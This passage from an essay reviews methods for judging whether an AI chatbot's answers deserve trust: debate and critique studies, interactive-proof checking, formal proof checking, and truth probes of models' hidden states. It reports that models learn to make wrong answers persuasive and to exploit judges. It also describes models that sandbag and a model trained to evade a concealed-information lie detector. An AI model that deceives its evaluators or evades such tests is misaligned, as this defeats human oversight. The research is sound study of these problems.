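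The successful judges used the critic's objections to find out where to look, so they did not need to credit the critic with knowledge. This is a plausible explanation of when debate works, but it rests on five pairs of models. In each pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so we cannot tell from the study how much each one matters.

Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit. If that holds elsewhere, the tenant could skip the debate and ask one well-informed critic to name the weakest point in the chatbot's answer.

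### Judges who know that the model is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time deserves no trust, so the judge loses nothing by ignoring the consultant. People usually consult chatbots because they expect them to be right. A judge who listens to arguments should therefore do better than someone who accepts the model's answer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Confirmation bias*. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question an older OpenAI model and knew that it was right most of the time. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

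People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer. That answer was wrong 192 times, and people ended up with the right one in 72 of these cases. It was right 576 times, but going by the published figures, people must have rejected it in about 100 of those. In 40 of the 72 successes, people had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In 20 others, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

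Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards its initial answer than the others did, and were more often right when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reading arguments for the other side may therefore reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, without making people much better judges overall.

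The second study gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 of GPT-4's answers. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online, and half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written for them to investigate. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

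A judge's task becomes harder as the model improves. Suppose a judge catches half of a model's wrong answers to two-choice questions. If the model is right 75% of the time, the judge must reject fewer than 17% of its right answers to do better than he would by accepting every answer. If the model is right 95% of the time, he must reject fewer than 3%.

### Explanations that hide mistakes

If people cannot tell a persuasive wrong answer from a right one, training a model on their approval rewards both equally. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that this training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to evaluators.

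In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's explanations help a rater tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They compared versions of two small open models from different stages of training, using other AI models as raters. Without explanations, the raters accepted some wrong answers to school arithmetic problems. For one of the models, raters recognised about 72% of these as wrong when they read explanations from a version not yet trained on preferences, but only about 60% when the explanations came from a version that had been. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent explanations removed cues that something was wrong.

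This supports Wen and colleagues' finding but does not replicate it with people. Zhu and colleagues did run a small study in which 19 undergraduates judged a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

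Seeing the explanation raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% for AI raters that had to reply immediately. But the raters reached 85.0% without it when they had room to work through the problem themselves. An explanation may therefore be most useful to a judge who could have solved the problem but has not tried.

Zhu and colleagues could not make explanations more useful by rewording them or matching their tone to the model's confidence. The two methods that worked added information. One compared the explanation of a mathematics problem with other attempts at the same problem, and the other used an outside fact-check for factual questions.

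Debate might counter the effect of rewarding models for approval, because an opponent has a reason to expose a persuasive mistake. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. Wells and colleagues found that this training improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained this way exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback.

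### Questions with a known chance of exposing a mistake

A judge has better protection against a persuasive speaker if he chooses the questions and can check the replies. In an interactive proof, an idea from computer science, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover in a way that is likely to expose a false claim whatever the prover says. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person could question a language model like this. In their main example, a chatbot claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser tests the claim as follows:

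1. She lists everything that must hold, for instance that Lee's keynote does not overlap with Lee's panel.
2. She picks a requirement at random and asks the chatbot for the relevant entries.
3. She compares the entries with the original records and rejects the schedule if the requirement fails.
4. She repeats this until enough checks have passed, or rejects the schedule if she runs out of time.

If there are J requirements and at least one fails, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a conflict. A bad schedule therefore passes n checks with a probability of at most (1 − 1/J)ⁿ, provided the organiser makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements, an organiser who carries out 90% of her checks correctly would need more than 300 passed checks to bring that probability below 5%, so she would do better to go through the whole list.

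Random checks are much more powerful for some problems. Suppose a chatbot claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The judge picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with the column multiplied by C. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. A wrong table has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks. For tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, the standard way of working out C takes a million multiplications, while each check takes about 30,000.

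Zhang and colleagues' main contribution is to allow for human error. More checks make it less likely that a false claim passes, but each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the chatbot may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. They prove limits on both kinds of error, and show that several easy checks can be safer than one complete check that people often get wrong. They assumed their figures for human reliability and have not yet tested the method on people.

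They did report simulations in which one model questioned another freely, without checks of this kind. On 198 difficult science questions, answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted and the other model had not revised were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. Questioning did not work as a filter on 513 harder questions, where the subject was too hard for Haiku. Haiku accepted 32% of the other model's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones.

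A critic who knew about Lee's double booking could save the organiser hundreds of checks. But the organiser learns nothing from a critic's silence unless she trusts the critic to speak up, whereas random checks don't require that trust. The tenant has to rely on a critic, because nobody can list everything that a correct reading of his lease must satisfy.

### When a computer checks the argument

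Mathematicians come closest to replacing trust with checking. They can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If every step passes, nobody has to credit the author with knowledge, because the proof is valid even if it came from a liar or a model that guessed.

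This question became important on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but OpenAI said that some of those without them could contain issues.

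International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists major claims, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. It reports that the mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings.

Even a proof that passes the checker establishes only the formal statement, and someone has to confirm that this statement matches the author's claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 7 is 0. A model could therefore prove in Lean that "a − b is never negative" for natural numbers a and b. A reader who took the minus sign in its ordinary sense would think the model had proved something false. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that checking a formal object does not show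 that it matches the original claim in ordinary language.

Mistakes of this kind are usually easier to find than mistakes in a proof, because the statement and its definitions tend to be much shorter. But finding them requires knowing the subject. A reader who knows neither Lean nor the mathematics still depends on testimony that the checker accepted the proof and that the formal statement is correct. Anyone with a computer can repeat the check, so others would soon discover a false report about it. But the reader has to trust mathematicians that the formal statement matches the theorem.

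A proof checker also cannot show whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as "open", had used the word to mean only that he did not know of a solution.

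So far, the known failures in the 2026 release fit the view that formal checking matters. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within days and that none of them had a Lean proof. But three is a small number, and reviewers may have looked hardest at the manuscripts that no computer had checked.

Mathematicians had to evaluate those manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". When the article's author asked ChatGPT about the results, it called one of the most prominent "a serious hallucination". Readers who cannot check the proof can check this objection only if ChatGPT names a step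 they can follow, so its verdict does not settle whether the proof is correct.

Other mathematicians responded to the importance of the results or to how OpenAI released them. The Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that the Riemann result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal". After OpenAI announced an earlier proof in September, more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, shared a statement about the October release from a group that wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the field. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the group described publishing over 700 files at once as a show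 of power rather than scholarship.

The concern about understanding would remain even if every proof had passed the checker, because a mathematician could know that a theorem was true without being able to follow its proof. In Goldman's terms, she would have good reason to believe the conclusion but no direct justification from the argument.

### Testing arguments against simple acceptance

Outside mathematics, the main question is whether arguments can make judges more accurate than they would be if they just accepted the answer of a far more knowledgeable model. Recchia and colleagues came closest to testing this with people, but their models were weak by the standards of late 2026 and had not been specially trained to persuade these judges.

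A better experiment would use questions that specialists have settled but the judges cannot answer. A strong model would choose its own answer to each question. The researchers would randomly assign judges to see the answer alone, the answer with the model's argument, the answer and argument with one critique, or a full debate. They would repeat the experiment with models trained to win the judges' approval, and count how often judges accept wrong answers separately from how often they reject right ones.

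Researchers would need about 1,100 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%. Most existing studies used much smaller groups.

If judges who saw a critique or a debate did better than they would by simply accepting the answer, even with models trained to persuade them, the arguments would be helping them find the truth. If this advantage disappeared after the models were trained to persuade, the judges would mainly have been responding to signs that a persuasive speaker can fake. The researchers should also vary how much more the models know than the judges. If the advantage shrank steadily as this gap grew, that would be a warning against relying on debate to supervise the most capable systems.

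## Whether a model's internal states show what it knows

A judge who reads a chatbot's arguments sees only its text, and training can make a wrong answer read as well as a right one. Jurors have a similar difficulty with human witnesses, since they cannot observe a witness's thoughts and a polygraph measures only bodily reactions such as sweating. But anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes while processing a sentence. If some pattern in those numbers showed whether the model had the right answer, evaluators would have a new kind of evidence about a speaker.

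The tenant could not collect this evidence himself, because he would need a copy of the chatbot and the skill to examine it, and companies rarely let outsiders examine the internal states of their best models. Most of the research below uses small open models, and the tenant would have to trust the researchers' findings.

### How a probe works

When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a probability, for instance that a statement is true. Researchers usually train one as follows:

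1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the hidden state at the last word.
3. They give each number in the list a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They test the probe on statements that were not used in training.

Suppose, to keep the example small, that a hidden state has only two numbers.

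| Statement | Hidden state | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | true |
| Rome is in Italy | (2, 4) | true |
| Paris is in Italy | (−2, 4) | false |
| Rome is in France | (−3, 1) | false |

The first number separates the true statements from the false ones and the second does not, so training might give them weights of 1 and 0. If "Madrid is in Spain" produces the hidden state (2, 5), the weighted sum is 2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻²), converts this to an 88% probability that the statement is true.

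Probes of a model's hidden states are sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe favours "no". They tested two older models on three sets of questions, and the probes were more accurate in every comparison, by margins ranging from under 1 percentage point to more than 20.

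Liu and colleagues found few cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. In most disagreements, at least one of them was unsure, so the disagreements do not show that the models knew the answers and lied. The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, while the models had answered without any. After the researchers trained one of the models on labelled examples too, its answers were better than the probe's on two of the three sets. They also warn that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

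### The answer key behind a probe

Step 1 requires statements already known to be true or false. Researchers who train a probe on statements about capital cities have to assume that it also works on statements about the tenant's lease. They cannot check this on his question without knowing the answer, and if they knew it, he would not need the probe. A probe therefore has the same weakness as a track record, since both are tested on questions with known answers and then trusted on a question without one.

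Researchers can test the assumption indirectly by training a probe on one subject and trying it on another whose answers they also know. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) reports such tests on 16 open models, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Three common kinds of probe worked poorly on subjects they weren't trained on. A probe that did carry over between these subjects would deserve more trust, but it might still fail on a Japanese lease, which differs more from all three than they do from one another.

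The key also records what people think is true, which may differ from what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can look at a map and label this false, but Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data. A probe trained on such labels may learn to reproduce people's classifications instead of the model's.

### The search for truth without labels

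Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without an answer key. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method works like this:

1. Answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the two hidden states.
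2. Subtract the average "yes" state from every "yes" state and the average "no" state from every "no" state, so that the probe does not simply detect the last word.
3. Look for a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with the lowest average penalty.

The penalty for each question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the penalty is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by giving 50% to everything. The total penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 90% and 10%, 0.25 for 50% and 50%, and 1.13 for 90% and 80%.

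On ten sets of questions, the probes trained without labels were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after correction for a bias towards one reply. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the test questions. This reduced one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the probe's.

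Burns and colleagues still used labels to decide which verdict means "true", because the method gives exactly the same penalty to a probe that reverses every verdict. They picked the reading that better matched the answer key, although they also described a way to avoid this in principle.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth also have this structure. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the word "cat", a probe can give "yes" 100% and "no" 0% when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 100% and leave no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero, the lowest possible. The proof does not show that a search will find such probes.

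Farquhar and colleagues then showed that searches for knowledge do find unrelated features. They gave a model positive and negative film reviews, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. The label-free probes became no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, some perfectly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that Burns and colleagues had implicitly assumed that knowledge would be the most prominent difference left once they removed the difference between "yes" and "no".

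In another experiment, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to detect her opinion rather than whether the review was positive. This result is harder to interpret than the "Banana" result because the text described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. If that description were true, her opinion would be some evidence of the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble separating what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

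### Right answers that a model never gives

Recent work mostly uses labels again, but tests more carefully what the probe has learned. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models contain more facts than they output. They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing each right answer with each plausible wrong one and counting how often the right one scores higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a probe of its hidden states ranks answers better than any score based on its output.

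One question in the study was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a 76% probability and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight comparisons. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to produce them put the acceptable answer first in three pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

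Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions and drew 1,000 answers to each. The probes ranked answers better than the best output-based score by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. To keep the probes from learning the facts during training, the researchers made sure that no person, product or other item appeared in both the training and test questions.

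Some of the 9% may be luck. In the Volvo example, a random ranking would put both right answers above all four wrong ones 1 time in 15. The average gap appeared for every model and every kind of question, which is too consistent to be luck. But part of that gap may come from the probes' training, which the output-based scores did not have.

Radford asked whether a hesitant history student knows the answer, and a similar question arises for a model that ranks "Volvo Buses" first. The student gave the date when asked, but a user who asks Gemma about the bus will probably get "BMW", so on Craig's account the model is a poor informant whatever its hidden states contain. Researchers can currently recover only a little of this information. Gekhman and colleagues raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% by drawing 1,000 answers and choosing the one the probe ranked highest. Accuracy would have been 32.0%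 if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### Statements a model has no basis to judge

A probe that can only return "true" or "false" cannot show that a model lacks an answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with statements about things they had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model can have learned to be true or false. They let ordinary two-way probes abstain when the result was unclear, but the probes often labelled such statements true or false with confidence.

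Their own probe combines separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", and it did better both on the subject it was trained on and on the others. The detectors for truth and falsehood were not opposites. If they had been, they would lie along one line and a measure called effective rank would be close to 1, but it averaged 1.93 out of a possible 2. So a low score for truth does not necessarily mean that a model treats a statement as false.

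Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also checked whether the models use what the probe finds. They pushed the hidden state in the "true" direction just before a model completed a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in". This changed the probability of the right word more than that of a random word. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for one of the simpler probes.

Made-up names are a convenient but unusual test of ignorance, so a detector for "neither" might respond to the strangeness of "Staakess" and "Marbate" rather than to the absence of an answer. The tenant's lease contains only ordinary words, but the chatbot may still have no basis for its reading of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for tests on more natural examples, such as events after a model's training.

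### Remembering and being right

Some false answers come from associations a model has learned. Barack Obama worked in Chicago for years, so his name often appears near the city's in training text. That association can help a model complete a true sentence about his life in Chicago, but it can also lead the model to say wrongly that he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states reflect whether a model is recalling something about its subject more than whether the result is true.

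Cheang and colleagues gave two models 12,293 sentences to complete, each about a named person or thing. For every wrong completion, they blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as driven by an association with the name if the block changed the predictions more than it did for the average right answer. Llama made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others.

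They then trained probes to separate right answers from each kind of error. When the error had little to do with the name, Llama's probes scored the right answer above the wrong one 91% to 93% of the time. When the error came from an association, they did so only 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training Llama to decline to answer worked no better. It learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to errors with little connection to the name, but only 33% of those that led to errors from an association.

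These association errors are more common with well-known subjects. They made up about 29% of Llama's errors on subjects with the most-visited Wikipedia pages, compared with about 1% on those with the least-visited. A probe may therefore give the least protection on the topics people ask about most.

Cheang and colleagues identified association errors partly by their internal resemblance to right answers, so some of the similarity results from how they chose the errors. But they also found it in other measurements, and an evaluator will encounter these errors no matter how researchers classify them. The experiments cover only short factual completions by two small models.

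These results don't necessarily conflict with hidden knowledge, because the two studies gave their probes different tasks. Gekhman and colleagues' probes compared several answers to the same question, while Cheang and colleagues' probes had to judge answers to different questions. A probe could rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace and still score a wrong answer about Obama higher than a right answer about someone obscure. A user who has only one answer to one question needs a probe that can do the second task, which is harder.

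### A concealed information test for models

Police investigators can use the concealed information test, which dates from 1959, to find out whether a suspect knows something without asking for a confession. If the thief took a gold watch, they might mention a silver ring, a pearl necklace, a gold watch and a camera, and measure the suspect's bodily response to each. An innocent person has no reason to react more to the watch.

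Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted it to detect a model that hides an answer. The adaptation works in three steps:

1. Take multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when nothing leads it to hide the answer, and record its hidden state at the end of each option.
2. Average the difference between the right option and the wrong ones. The result is a direction that indicates recognition.
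3. On a new question, find the option whose hidden state lies furthest in that direction, and compare it with the answer the model gives.

Dingeto told eight models to give answers they knew were wrong. A test of the models' internal states still identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it succeeded only 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The test also worked on models other researchers had trained to underperform. When Dingeto used a training method that removes knowledge of a subject, the test's success rate on that subject fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never known.

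The test needs a list of candidate answers, which researchers can sometimes build from the model's own outputs. To flag a concealed answer, it also needs a copy of the model from before anyone trained it to hide things. Dingeto trained one model to evade the test, and the model succeeded. If the test finds no knowledge, it cannot show whether training removed the knowledge or the model never had it.

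Dingeto calls the test "reference-free" because it needs no separate honest model or collection of labelled statements. But it still needs an answer key, because step 1 uses questions that somebody has confirmed the model answered correctly. The key can be very small, since ten such questions were enough for one model.

The test is better evidence of sincerity than of knowledge, because it checks for answers that a model gives correctly under honest conditions and then withholds. If the tenant's chatbot has misread *shikikin* as *reikin*, it may "recognise" the wrong reading and report it faithfully, and the test will not detect the error.

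### True, treated as true, or commonly said

A probe that has learned to separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Italy" might be detecting whether a statement is true, whether the model treats it as true, or whether people commonly say it. High accuracy on simple facts cannot show which one the probe detects, because the three nearly always coincide for such facts.

No probe can detect truth directly. Suppose a court changed the law on deposits yesterday, and the chatbot cannot look it up. The statement "the landlord may keep the deposit" has gone from true to false, but the chatbot's hidden states have not changed, so the probe will give the same result as before.

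The tenant would learn little about the chatbot in particular from a probe that detects what people commonly say. The probe would be right wherever popular opinion is right, but it would label the myth about Philadelphia as true.

To credit the chatbot with knowledge, the tenant needs a probe that detects what the model treats as true, because knowing something requires more than having the words available. The probe can help him judge the chatbot's sincerity by showing whether the answer on the screen matches the one the model relies on internally. He also needs separate evidence that what the chatbot treats as true about such leases is usually correct.

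Researchers could find out what a probe detects by choosing statements on which the three possibilities give different verdicts.

| Statement | Verdict if the probe detects truth | If it detects what the model treats as true | If it detects what people commonly say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular myth that the model rejects | false | false | true |
| A false claim that researchers have trained the model to rely on | false | true | false |
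| A very recent event that the model has not learned about | true | false | false |

To check a probe of a model's internal states, researchers would need another way to tell what the model treats as true. Suppose they train a model on invented reports that a museum has moved across the river. If the model then sends visitors over the bridge to the museum when someone asks it to plan a walk, it is relying on the claim.

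The training would also repeat the claim many times, so a probe that detects only familiar wording might classify it as true too. The researchers should train a second copy on the same number of texts in which some people repeat the claim and others correct them. This copy should plan a walk to the old address. If a probe classifies the claim as true in both copies, it is responding to how often people say it, but if it does so only in the first, it is tracking what the model relies on.

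Researchers should repeat the comparison with hundreds of claims in several subjects, and with models trained to hide what they rely on. If a probe passed, lawyers could use it on leases they had already read to see how often the chatbot's internal verdicts were correct.
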